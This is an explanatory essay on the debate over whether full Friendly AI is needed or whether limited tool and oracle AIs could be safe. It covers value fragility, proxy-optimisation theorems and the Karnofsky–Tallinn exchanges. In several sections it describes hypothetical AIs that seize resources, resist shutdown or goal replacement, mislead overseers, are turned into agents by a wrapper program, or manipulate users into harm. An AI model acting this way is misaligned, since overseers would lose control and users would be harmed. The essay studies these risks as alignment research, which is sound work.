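# Is friendliness the hard part of building safe AI, or can safe limited AIs come before general intelligence?

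## What is the disagreement about?

Friendly AI means a powerful artificial intelligence whose goals stay good for humanity however capable it becomes. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the charity he helped found, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013), built their work around this idea during the 2000s. They expected that someone would eventually create a machine far more intelligent than people. They thought it would reshape the world to suit whatever goal it had, so its makers would have to get the goal right before they switched it on.

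Critics of this programme think it demands too much. They argue that an AI can be safe without having the whole of human values right, as long as its developers keep it clear of seriously harmful goals by restricting what it can do, what it aims at or how it may act. Such limited AIs would arrive before general intelligence and help people prepare for it. The usual reply is that this is partly right but settles little, because while one laboratory runs its safe limited AI, a company, state or group that takes fewer precautions can build a smarter-than-human system with no such limits.

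### How the exchanges began

The dispute took shape over a question about where to donate. Holden Karnofsky was a co-founder of GiveWell, which assesses charities for donors, and people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. Early in 2011 he interviewed members of its staff. He told them that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI threatens humanity's existence, but doubted that their particular work would help. He said that talking to one of their donors, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, might change his mind. The two spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, with Dario Amodei on the call, and argued by email until late June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the correspondence. A year later, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the charity. Yudkowsky and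 the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, both wrote replies. On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met with Amodei, then a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student there. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). MIRI also published a list of their disagreements, which all five had approved.

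### What Friendly AI was supposed to be

An agent is an AI that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Theorists often describe the goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so the agent can rank its options. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates the difficulty of writing such a function with the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse sets to work filling a cauldron. The broom's function gives 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. Mickey's own function would also subtract 10 if the workshop flooded and a million if someone died, and it would include many other terms he never thought to write down. The broom floods the workshop because its function has no penalty for flooding.

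Full friendliness means having all of those terms right. Yudkowsky thought that near misses would be worth little. In his view, which he called the fragility of value, leaving out a tenth of what makes human values complicated would make the value of the resulting world fall very steeply. At the 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser gave the example of an AI that gets everything right except consciousness. The future it produces might look busy and prosperous, but nobody would be there to experience it, so he scored it at zero percent rather than 99 percent.

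Nobody can write out the full list of human values, so Yudkowsky's most complete statement of the aim was indirect. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and would act on that. The programmers would supply a method for inferring the values instead of the values themselves. People feel losses more keenly than equal gains, for instance, and the AI would have to work out what they would prefer without that quirk. Yudkowsky called this a very primitive example of what the work might require. He also pointed out that a machine built to make paperclips would not need to do this, because it can predict and manipulate people perfectly well with the quirk left in. By then he had set CEV aside as too difficult for the time being.

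In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky estimated that choosing the AI's values was about 10 percent of the work. The other 90 percent was building the rest of the machine so that the AI keeps its goal while it improves itself. He gave the reason in a comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an essay that Kaj Sotala co-wrote in early 2013. Suppose that each time the AI rewrites its own code, there is an independent probability *p* that the rewrite corrupts the goal. The goal then survives *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the risk is one in a hundred million per rewrite, the goal has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a billion rewrites. Yudkowsky wrote that any such probability would add up to near-certain failure, which is a little too strong, because at one in a trillion the goal would survive 99.9 percent of the time. But establishing a rate that low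 by trial and error would take trillions of trials, and he concluded that the designers would need something closer to proof.

"Friendliness" therefore covers two tasks, choosing a good goal and preserving it through self-modification. If an AI never rewrites itself, much of the second task is unnecessary. Karnofsky saw this early and argued to Tallinn that the institute's work mattered only if powerful AI took the form of a program that rewrites its own source code.

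### Why a very intelligent machine might do harm

According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence can go with almost any goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis contradicts the natural assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that turning the planet into paperclips is foolish.

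Yudkowsky's argument for the thesis rests on a difference between beliefs and goals. If a machine comes to believe that objects fall upwards, "reality bites back", as he puts it, because its predictions fail and the healthy parts of the system can detect the fault. But if an error changes a tenth of the machine's utility function, no prediction fails, and the machine goes on forming accurate beliefs and uses them to pursue the altered goal.

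At the 2013 meeting, Amodei accepted the thesis as logically consistent and expected that the whole field would too if it were put to them in those terms. He and Karnofsky questioned how much it tells us about the machines engineers actually build. Karnofsky observed that programmers rarely have separate tests for a system's intelligence and its helpfulness. The makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, judged it by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so any AI that works may also have something like friendliness. Amodei similarly suggested that an AI with badly mistaken design assumptions would tend to fail before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to work in order to be safe but can work without being safe. The thesis is about which machines are possible, not how often ordinary engineering would produce a bad one, and in 2013 the participants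 had little beyond intuition for estimating that.

A second idea, instrumental convergence, explains how a goal can sound harmless and still be dangerous. It is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources, avoid shutdown and mislead those who might stop it. Suppose one AI's goal is to prove theorems and another's is to sell insurance. Neither goal includes gaining resources or surviving, but more computing power and money would help with both, and an AI can't pursue either once it is switched off. Yudkowsky compared blocking such behaviours case by case to a game of whack-a-mole. He thought a designer could imagine a fix for any one of them, but that there were a hundred, and that they would keep appearing unless the designer had aligned the AI's values with ours or found some other general solution.

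Together, the two ideas create a timing problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Friendly AI* (2017) describes it for a machine that grows gradually from below human intelligence to far above it. Early on, people can replace the machine's goals at will, but it isn't intelligent enough to understand what they want. Later it may understand them perfectly, but by then it may also be powerful enough to stop them from replacing its goals.

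How strongly all this applies depends on the goal. An order that a machine can finish, such as making one pot of tea by four o'clock, gives it much weaker reasons to hoard resources than an order to make as much tea as possible. But a machine that kept trying to raise its certainty about the tea from 99.9 percent to 99.99 could still gather far more resources than it needed. The participants therefore spent much of their time discussing what kind of AI they meant.

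### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AIs by how they respond to people, and Tallinn passed the scheme on to Karnofsky in May 2011, before Bostrom's book was out. An oracle only answers questions, and people decide what to do with the answers. A genie, or task AI, carries out an order of limited scope and then stops. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of open-ended, long-term goals, somewhat like a trustee who is told to look after an endowment for decades and does so without checking with anyone before each decision.

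Karnofsky added the tool AI, which calculates and displays options and leaves every action to people. His example was Google Maps, which ranks routes but does not drive the car. Tools and oracles overlap a good deal, and in 2011 he described his proposal as a form of oracle. In 2012 he separated the two because his tool had no utility function of its own, and he had found that people at the institute pictured an oracle as a machine with one. In their picture, the oracle's makers either confined it or carefully designed it to be helpful.

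The case for full friendliness is strongest for a sovereign, because it acts on its goals without human oversight. Yudkowsky came to agree that the other types might be less demanding to design. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on a website where he and others set out their thinking about AI, gives several reasons why a genie could be easier to make safe. It can query its user during the work, and it needs only as much power as the job requires. Describing how to cure cancer without terrible side effects, though still hard, may also be simpler than describing everything that people value. The entry describes the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also notes that the people who control a genie are tempted to misuse it for as long as they have it, whereas the makers of a sovereign face that temptation mainly while they are building it.

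### Four claims

The participants often met an argument about one question with an argument about another. The reassuring position, that safe limited AI makes friendliness unnecessary, contains at least four claims, and each of them could be true or false on its own:

1. Developers can keep an AI from having non-trivially bad goals without giving it the whole of human values.
2. An AI limited in this way is still useful enough to matter.
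3. Developers can build such an AI before general intelligence arrives, and it stays limited.
4. Nobody else then builds something unsafe.

A goal is non-trivially bad if pursuing it competently would do serious harm. A hospital system that kept patients alive regardless of their suffering or wishes would have such a goal, while a music service that recommends slightly dull songs has only an imperfect one. General intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. By June 2011, Karnofsky and Tallinn were discussing something more capable, a machine better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming itself. Someone who uses the usual definition may reach a different conclusion about whether limited AI comes first.

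Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei mostly argued for claims 1 to 3. Yudkowsky had described an AI that learns to please people, using their smiles as feedback, and ends up covering the universe with smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei found this whole class of failure implausible. Karnofsky thought that a machine that only gave advice could still help its users cure every disease, or build weapons that would let them take over the world. He also thought it overwhelmingly likely that people working with narrow AIs, each good at one kind of task, would overtake the institute's research before AGI existed. Steinhardt preferred to describe the whole field without mentioning friendliness. In the summary *Conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (Steinhardt and Muehlhauser, 2014), he presents AI safety as avoiding unacceptable errors in software that people increasingly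 rely on. The first claim still has defenders. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a response to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with a tangle of alien drives might still behave safely in new situations, as today's models do to some extent.

Tallinn's argument relied largely on what other people would do. He conceded that an advice-giving AGI was possible, but thought rival groups would be under enormous pressure to make theirs as powerful as they could. He put the probability that narrow AI would prevent the arrival of AGI at "significantly below 50%". Yudkowsky's position is less clear. In 2013 he disputed the first three claims as well, and said that an oracle without goals might take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. In later comments on Arbital, he thought a sovereign was more likely than not to be much harder to build than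 a genie that keeps its side effects small. He thus conceded much of claim 1, though he never suggested that the genie would be easy to build.

Limited AI is enough only if all four claims hold. Someone who thinks each is 80 percent likely, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four hold at only 41 percent. Tallinn made a similar argument in 2011. He restated Karnofsky's position as near-certainty that the first AGI would be an adviser, that it would have no side effects and that nobody would use it to create an AGI of another kind. He said the number of "ANDs" alone brought his own estimate below 10 percent. Karnofsky disliked the wording but accepted it as close enough. In 2012 Karnofsky made the same complaint about the institute, calling its scenario far more specific and conjunctive than it first appears. The complaint is fair against both positions, since the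 institute's forecast also needed several things to go a particular way.

Which claim fails makes a practical difference. If developers cannot avoid giving an AI seriously harmful goals unless they give it all of human values, then friendliness is the hard part and research on it comes first. If the only failure is that somebody else builds something unsafe, a finished theory of friendliness does not help directly, because the less careful developer would not use it. Both sides accepted this. Karnofsky argued that a programmer reckless enough to unleash a powerful agent would be unlikely to slow the project down to add friendliness, and that the remedy was security against such people. Yudkowsky told the 2013 meeting that he had never had much hope of handing safety results to a random project that was about to destroy the world.

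The institute's answer was to have a Friendly AI running before anyone built an unfriendly one, so that the friendly machine could provide protection. This plan depends on the first attempt at full friendliness succeeding, which Karnofsky thought very unlikely. He put the chance that switching on the machine would lead to disaster at more than 90 percent, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the safety of its utility function.

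## Does an AI have to share human values in full to avoid harmful goals?

Yudkowsky argues that an AI needs full friendliness because human values are too complex for any short description to capture, and so fragile that getting them almost right is worth little. If he is right about both, a developer can't make an AI's goals harmless by giving it a rough version of what people want.

### The complexity of wishes

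In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which repeatedly resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. It has no mind and can't take instructions in English. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, is outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. He shows the Pump her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

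He could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from an upstairs window and break her neck. The Pump also has a regret button and avoids almost any future in which he presses it, but a burning beam crushes him before he can reach it.

The owner wants his mother alive, but he also cares about her health and peace of mind. He would reluctantly give up the family dog to save her, but not a stranger's life. Yudkowsky adds examples involving convicted murderers and the last copies of a Bach fugue. Nobody can tell in advance which of these preferences the Pump's method of saving her will affect. Yudkowsky grants that the full set is finite, because a brain is finite, but he thinks it is very large, and he concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

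He makes an exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. Limited AI would have to fit within that exception, and the Pump shows why power matters. Suppose a fire crew has a one in a hundred chance of reaching the mother in time and the gas main has a one in a million chance of exploding. The rescue starts out 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the owner's settings favour the explosion by a factor of 100, because it throws her further, the rescue is still 100 times as likely. If they favour it by a factor of a million, the explosion becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue. The wish is equally incomplete in both cases, but the machine's stronger push makes it lethal in the second.

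### The fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky gives examples of how much harm leaving out a single part of human values could do. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of our values except boredom, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real, so it keeps feeling that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.

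Yudkowsky argues that most agents would try new things only as far as doing so served their goals, and would then repeat the best option they had found. This is his answer to the objection that any intelligent agent would need something like boredom to avoid missing better options. He regards the human desire for novelty for its own sake as an accident of evolution. His argument is persuasive for agents with a simple fixed goal. It applies less to an AI that learns its goals from people, because people often complain about boredom and the AI could learn from this that they value novelty.

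His claim is also narrower than its title suggests. He thinks several different omissions could each ruin the future on their own, but not that every omission would. *Losing the Future*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about AIs that value happiness and little else. They might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, which the essay calls a tragedy compared with the richer future people could have had.

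### Smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to give machines good motives without writing the motives down. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then use what those machines learned as the basic motive of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky responded that a superintelligence with this motive might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In his *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than truth. Hibbard thought that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any person does, so it would be very unlikely to mistake a molecular smiley face for a human smile.

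Yudkowsky gave two answers in *Magical Categories* (2008). The first was that examples do not determine a concept. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept divides those images into the ones that fit it and the ones that don't, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Any realistic set of labelled photographs is compatible with a vast number of them, including some that count molecular smiley faces as smiles. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises. He illustrated this with a story about a neural network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks, though he could not trace the story to a source. The network did well on photographs it had never seen, but when the army tested it, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network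 had learned to recognise the weather.

His other answer assumes a perfect recogniser. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire a real human face into a permanent smile and make copies. Its concept of a smile is exactly right here, but its goal is still wrong because Hibbard wanted smiles only as a sign of happiness.

Steinhardt and Amodei attacked this second version in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Steinhardt calls such a system "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI" and Amodei says that its model of the world is very brittle. They couldn't see how a machine that confused happiness with a smiley face had managed to make anyone happy. Yudkowsky replied that the machine "totally understood the difference" and that the programmers had watched it make people happy 10,000 times and wrongly taken this as evidence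 of what it was trying to do.

Steinhardt then made a better objection. He said that the world changes all the time, and that a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. This is true of changes that stop an AI from achieving its own goal, because its makers will see it fail and fix it. But in the example, a new ability lets the machine achieve its goal in a way its makers hadn't foreseen, and earlier changes in the world would not have revealed the problem. Failed predictions wouldn't reveal it either, because wanting smiles instead of happiness doesn't make any of the machine's predictions wrong.

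### Would an AI learn what is good for people anyway?

Steinhardt agreed that an AI can't learn what to value from facts about the world alone. But he thought it would form a concept of what people want, because it would need one to predict what they do. Its designers could use that concept even if the AI had no reason to act on it.

Yudkowsky doubted this. In the Open Philanthropy transcript he defines a natural category as one a learner forms when it has seen three things and is trying to predict a fourth. If the learner draws the boundary in the wrong place, its predictions get worse. He thought moral categories were different, and gave the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. An AI could predict everything that would happen to her body without deciding whether she was still a person. Examples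 from the past wouldn't necessarily help either. *Magical Categories* points out that nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so pictures of living and dead Greeks contain no information about her case.

Yudkowsky expected the AI to learn a category of things that people agree to, including all the ways of fooling them, because an AI that ignored the effect of clever wording would make bad predictions about what people accept. Karnofsky asked whether there was really no natural difference between what makes people say "yay" and what a reasonable person would call flourishing. Amodei compared a crack addict with someone living a fulfilled life, and said that very different things must be going on in their brains. Yudkowsky agreed that the two people think differently. But he thought that once an AI understood each of them in enough detail to predict their behaviour, it would have no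 further use for distinguishing fulfilled lives from unfulfilled ones.

Steinhardt replied that an AI will predict people's agreement better if it separates its causes than if it lumps all agreement together. People may agree because they have thought a question through, because of an emotional appeal, or because someone has zapped their brain. He guessed that the AI would form perhaps a thousand concepts this way, and that one of them would be what a person actually desires. Yudkowsky accepted that the causes of agreement were natural categories, but not that any of them matched what people would want on reflection.

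Amodei suggested that an AI that dealt with people over a long period might need the concept of fulfilment, whereas one that overpowered them quickly might not. This seems right, and it means the answer depends partly on how the AI learns. Yudkowsky was thinking of a paperclip maximizer that studies people to outmaneuver them, but a machine could instead learn mainly by predicting what people write. People often call lives fulfilled or wasted, and the machine will predict their sentences badly if it can't distinguish the lives they mean.

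### What happens to the values that an objective leaves out

The informal arguments don't settle how much damage an incomplete goal does. Suppose an AI can divide ten units of a resource between two goods, in amounts x1 and x2, and the true value of a division is ln(x1) + ln(x2). Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and running out of either good is disastrous. The AI's objective depends only on x1.

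| x1 | x2 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the AI begins with one unit of the first good and nine of the second, true value rises as x1 increases until the split is even, and then it falls. It is still above its starting level at x1 = 8 and returns to that level at x1 = 9. Almost all the harm comes after that. Going from 9 to 9.99 lowers true value by 4.5 points, and the loss grows without limit as x2 approaches zero.

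Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together. If the AI's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the objective omits will be as low as possible. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the AI could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, so it would not have settled.

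A second theorem describes when this is ruinous. It concerns the set of states that the resource limit allows and that are worth at least *u*. Such a set is compact if it is closed and bounded, which here means roughly that changing the world too far in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or makes the world undesirable. If the set is compact for every *u*, then optimising any incomplete objective eventually brings true value down to any level, however low, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a model of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the objective covers only revenue and engagement quality, true value rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it started. It also ends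 below its starting point for every other pair of attributes the designers could choose.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows how much depends on the phrase "far enough". If something prevents x2 from falling below 2 in the toy case, the AI stops at 2.77 and has done more good than harm. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible score, even though optimisation can do damage when there is a limit to how bad things can get. His simpler condition is that some feature missing from the objective is above its minimum today, and that every achievable world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this condition is met, pursuing the objective for long enough will leave people worse off than if the AI had done nothing. This result holds whether or not value has a worst score, but it doesn't specify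 how long the decline takes.

Neth distinguishes between falling short of the best achievable outcome and ending up worse off than now, two kinds of loss that Yudkowsky's argument about fragility tends to conflate. In one of Neth's examples, people care equally about happiness and beauty, and the best achievable total is about 6.64. The AI's objective includes only happiness, and the resulting total is about 4.25. If the total started at 4, people have gained about 0.25, even though they are about 2.4 short of the best achievable total. If it started at 6, they have lost about 1.75. Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about how far the future falls short of the best one. A developer who only wants to avoid serious harm has a lower standard to meet, which is that the AI not make things worse than they are now, but an AI with an incomplete objective can fail to meet that too.

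The mathematics therefore supports Yudkowsky's point that an AI can do unlimited damage without being confused or hostile, just by thoroughly pursuing an objective that leaves something out. It also supports his critics, because an AI with the same objective is safe if it stops at eight units. The search for ways to make an AI stop in time has become its own field of research.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies that don't require a complete objective. The first is for the AI to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. In the toy case, an AI that starts with three units of the first good, two of the second and five to spare can raise the first to eight without changing the second, and true value rises from 1.79 to 2.77. They admit that it is hard to keep an AI from disturbing a large and unknown set of things. The second remedy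 is for people to keep changing the objective so that it always covers what matters most at the time. In the toy case, they would have to step in when there were five units of each good. This works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't prevent them from intervening.

Neth objects that people would need to know how much each attribute matters at every stage, but the problem was that they couldn't measure this. He thinks it more realistic to stop the AI whenever things seem to be getting worse. That still requires a machine that lets people switch it off, and the Outcome Pump didn't allow this even though it had a regret button.

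### Small errors and learned values

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that small errors in an AI's values need not be catastrophic. People's values differ too, and would probably still differ however long people reflected. So if an AI's values were no further from yours than another person's, a future shaped by the AI might be no worse for you than one shaped by that person. She also compared values to faces. Faces are complicated, and one without a nose would look terribly wrong, but image generators learn to produce convincing faces from photographs.

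The point about human disagreement holds only if the AI's errors resemble the differences between people. The errors in Yudkowsky's examples don't, since people disagree about how much novelty they want but hardly anybody would choose to repeat a single experience for ever. The comparison with faces shows that a machine can learn a complicated pattern that nobody could write down. But an image generator produces typical faces, while a search for the image that scores highest on some learned measure of "faceness" may find something that isn't a face. Neth cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which AI systems learned by trial and error to score well on a simplified model of the true reward. Much as in the recommendation example, performance improved and then declined. Small errors are easier to tolerate when the AI isn't searching for the highest possible score.

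In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued instead that language models can answer questions about human values much better than the old case for friendliness implied. A current model can identify blowing up a building as a bad way to rescue somebody's mother, and it can usually judge whether a goal justifies a dog's death, although nobody gave it a list of such judgements. If designers can consult such a model, they may no longer need to write the list themselves.

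MIRI replied that an AI can understand human values without caring about them. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that people were misrepresenting the essay. He wrote that neither he nor MIRI had claimed that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. The essay was about how much a designer has to build into the AI's goals.

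This is a fair reading of that essay, since its central example has no mind at all, but it is harder to reconcile with some of his other statements. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem of Friendly AI as one of communication, because no set of training examples can fully specify the boundaries of a concept like "good". In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he says superintelligences would be very good at learning concepts without supervision, but he doesn't think they have a natural ability to get moral concepts right. He also expected commercial AI to remain well below human levels of abstraction. Barnett is right that part of what once looked difficult now looks much easier.

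The remaining difficulty is making the AI act on the right concept. Steinhardt guesses that a person's actual desires would be one of a thousand concepts in the AI's model of people. If each yes-or-no answer from a trainer ruled out half the candidates, ten answers would be enough to find the right one, which is far easier than describing human values from scratch. But some of the concepts may give the same answer in every case the trainer can judge. "What is good for people" and "what people rate as good" match until the AI can deceive the person doing the rating, and no number of ratings from people it could have deceived will separate them. Using a language model as the judge has a similar problem, because a strong enough optimiser will look for outcomes that the judge gets wrong. MIRI's reply is therefore sound, but it doesn't show that training usually picks the wrong concept, which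 can only be settled by observing how trained systems behave.

### Which harms developers can exclude

Developers don't need a full theory of value to exclude a harm that they can describe and check for. The owner of the Outcome Pump could have asked for his mother to be outside, alive and uninjured an hour later, with nobody else hurt. That request is much shorter than a full description of human morality, and it rules out both the explosion and the broken neck. She might still come out badly frightened, and the dog might die, so the goal is imperfect, but it isn't seriously harmful like the one that led to the explosion. Limits on the money, time or computing power an AI may use are simpler still, because they don't mention values at all.

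Such descriptions work less well as the machine becomes more powerful, because it can find routes that nobody thought to forbid. They don't protect things that nobody measures. They also fail when the damage appears too late to undo, since the owner can't correct a wish after the building has exploded.

Manipulation is harder to exclude than physical injury, because defining it requires a judgement about values. Almost any adviser changes what people believe and do, and the line between informing people and manipulating them depends on which kinds of influence those people would endorse. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said that the absence of manipulation did not seem to be a natural category. Muehlhauser added that an AI might need something like coherent extrapolated volition to tell what counts as manipulation. Amodei proposed testing whether the AI's plans depend on how the human will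 react to what it says, which doesn't require deciding what people ought to want. But a system built to pass this test might be a poor teacher, because explaining something well depends on predicting how the listener will take it.

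## Could an AI that only answers questions be both powerful and safe?

An incomplete wish does harm only if something carries it out. When Tallinn referred Karnofsky to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2011, Karnofsky replied that the essay's argument worked well against an AI designed to bring about an outcome. The AI he had in mind would only report its answers, so a user who disliked its plan could change the request and ask again before anyone had acted on it.

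### The Google Maps AGI

Karnofsky modelled this machine on Google Maps. On 18 May he wrote it out as a program of a few lines, which he and Tallinn later published with the rest of their emails as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). It works like this:

1. The program reads the user's request and builds a utility function from it, so that outcomes closer to what the user wants get higher scores.
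2. It takes an action from a list of all possible actions and predicts the outcome, using a fixed set of data.
3. It scores the predicted outcome.
4. If the score is the highest so far, it stores the action as the new leader. It then returns to step 2 until it has tried every action on the list.
5. It reports the leading action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

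Suppose a traveller wants to reach the airport by nine as cheaply as possible, and the list contains a taxi, a bus and a walk. The program predicts that the taxi will arrive at 8.20 for $40, the bus at 8.50 for $3, and the walk will end at 11 and be free. The walk scores zero because it misses the deadline, and the bus scores higher than the taxi because it is cheaper. The program then displays the bus, and the traveller decides whether to board it.

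Karnofsky thought that existing people and computers could do everything except the prediction in step 2. He expected researchers to work out how the human brain turns data into predictions, then run the same method on better hardware with more data than any person could absorb.

In his 2012 criticism of the institute, reprinted in part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action scores highest. They differ in the last step, where a tool summarises the calculation for its user and an agent carries out the action. As long as programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can leave out the acting. If the calculation requires more data, the program can list what the user should collect and why. Karnofsky also saw no reason to expect deception, because the program scores actions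 in the world and nothing in it gives a misleading summary a higher score.

### Tallinn's objections

Tallinn described three scenarios for a limited oracle of this kind. It might be unable to predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do, in which case he thought it would be no more powerful than its creators. It might predict the effects of those changes better than its developers could and make them, growing more powerful each time. Or it might be capable of improving itself but refrain.

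At first Tallinn assumed that an oracle would refrain from acting only if its designers had built in some protective mechanism. Karnofsky couldn't see why, and sent him a two-line program that computes a prediction and prints it. Tallinn accepted the point, but he called such an oracle unstable because anybody could turn it into an agent by connecting a trivial "master program", which queries the oracle for the best next action, carries it out and repeats. In Tallinn's example, the queries are for which packets of data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the Earth's atmosphere. A different master program could query the oracle for improvements to the oracle's code and install them.

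Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work, though he wasn't sure a program that could only send data would achieve as much as a well-funded person. He also doubted that anyone sensible would try it. He thought even a greedy owner would rather ask the oracle for superweapons than let it act on its own. So the oracle might be safe as long as nobody turned it into a powerful agent, but doing so would take very little work.

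They also disagreed about how easily an oracle could improve itself. Karnofsky thought it might cure every disease and still be unable to improve its own method of prediction. He argued that evolution had developed the human method over millions of years of trial and error, which a computer could not repeat. Tallinn answered that evolution had built brains out of unsuitable materials and had selected them for spreading genes, so there was probably plenty left to improve. He suspected that a machine that couldn't write programs or predict people was a narrow AI, safe only because its abilities were limited.

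When Karnofsky asked which part of the program worried him, Tallinn named the prediction function. He had already suggested that anyone who thinks they have designed a safe oracle imagine asking it something extremely hard, such as whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. The oracle would have powerful components working towards an answer, and it might understand physics better than its makers. Tallinn asked what would guarantee that the computation had no harmful side effects, such as taking over more hardware. He later called the prediction function "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky answered that prediction was ordinary calculation. He argued that people can imagine the consequences of an action without performing it, and that computers evaluate complicated formulas every day without interfering in the world.

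Karnofsky is right that a fixed calculation on fixed hardware can't acquire more hardware. But he described what the prediction function should achieve, not how it would work. A program that predicts everything better than people do might have to write other programs, choose what to compute next or plan experiments, and his description doesn't rule any of that out.

Karnofsky's three conditions are that an adviser comes first, that it has no side effects, and that nobody uses it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn estimated the chance of all three at under 10 percent based only on how many there were. After weighing the other evidence, he thought the chance was probably below 1 percent. If the conditions are independent and equally likely, each has about a 46 percent chance when the total is 10 percent, and about 22 percent when the total is 1 percent. Tallinn attributed a total of 99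 percent to Karnofsky, which would require about 99.7 percent for each condition.

Karnofsky objected that any prediction can be rephrased as a long string of conditions. The conditions also aren't independent, since developers careful enough to start with an oracle would be less likely to let it create something else. But the difference between 22 and 99.7 percent is too large to come from the wording. As Karnofsky recognised, they mostly disagreed about how people would use such a machine, which computer science could not settle.

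### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky identified four parts of the program that nobody had explained how to build: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, searching for plans and explaining the result.

The search is harder than it looks in the program, because no computer can try every possible action. With ten options at each step, there are 10^50 possible 50-step plans. Yudkowsky compared this to solving a Rubik's Cube. Counting the moves in a given solution is easy, but it took about 30 years of research to show that some positions need 20 moves and to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. People can't produce such solutions unaided. They had to study the structure of the problem and write new programs, so an oracle that plans better than humanity would also need to do original research and write code. Because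 it can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible plans, the one it finds will depend on how it searches as well as on what the user asked for.

Explaining the plan is also difficult. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. An oracle might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could check that the protein folds as predicted. Designers could require plans that people understand, but then the program would have to choose its explanations by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky thought this would bring back the dangers that Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

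He illustrated this with an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur. A patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle tells him that he will soon die of it and that the report is 99.999 percent reliable. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Rewarding the oracle for how accurately the user understands its predictions doesn't rule out such an answer. Rewarding it for good outcomes instead would encourage useful lies, and rewarding it for the user's happiness would encourage it to persuade the user to take drugs.

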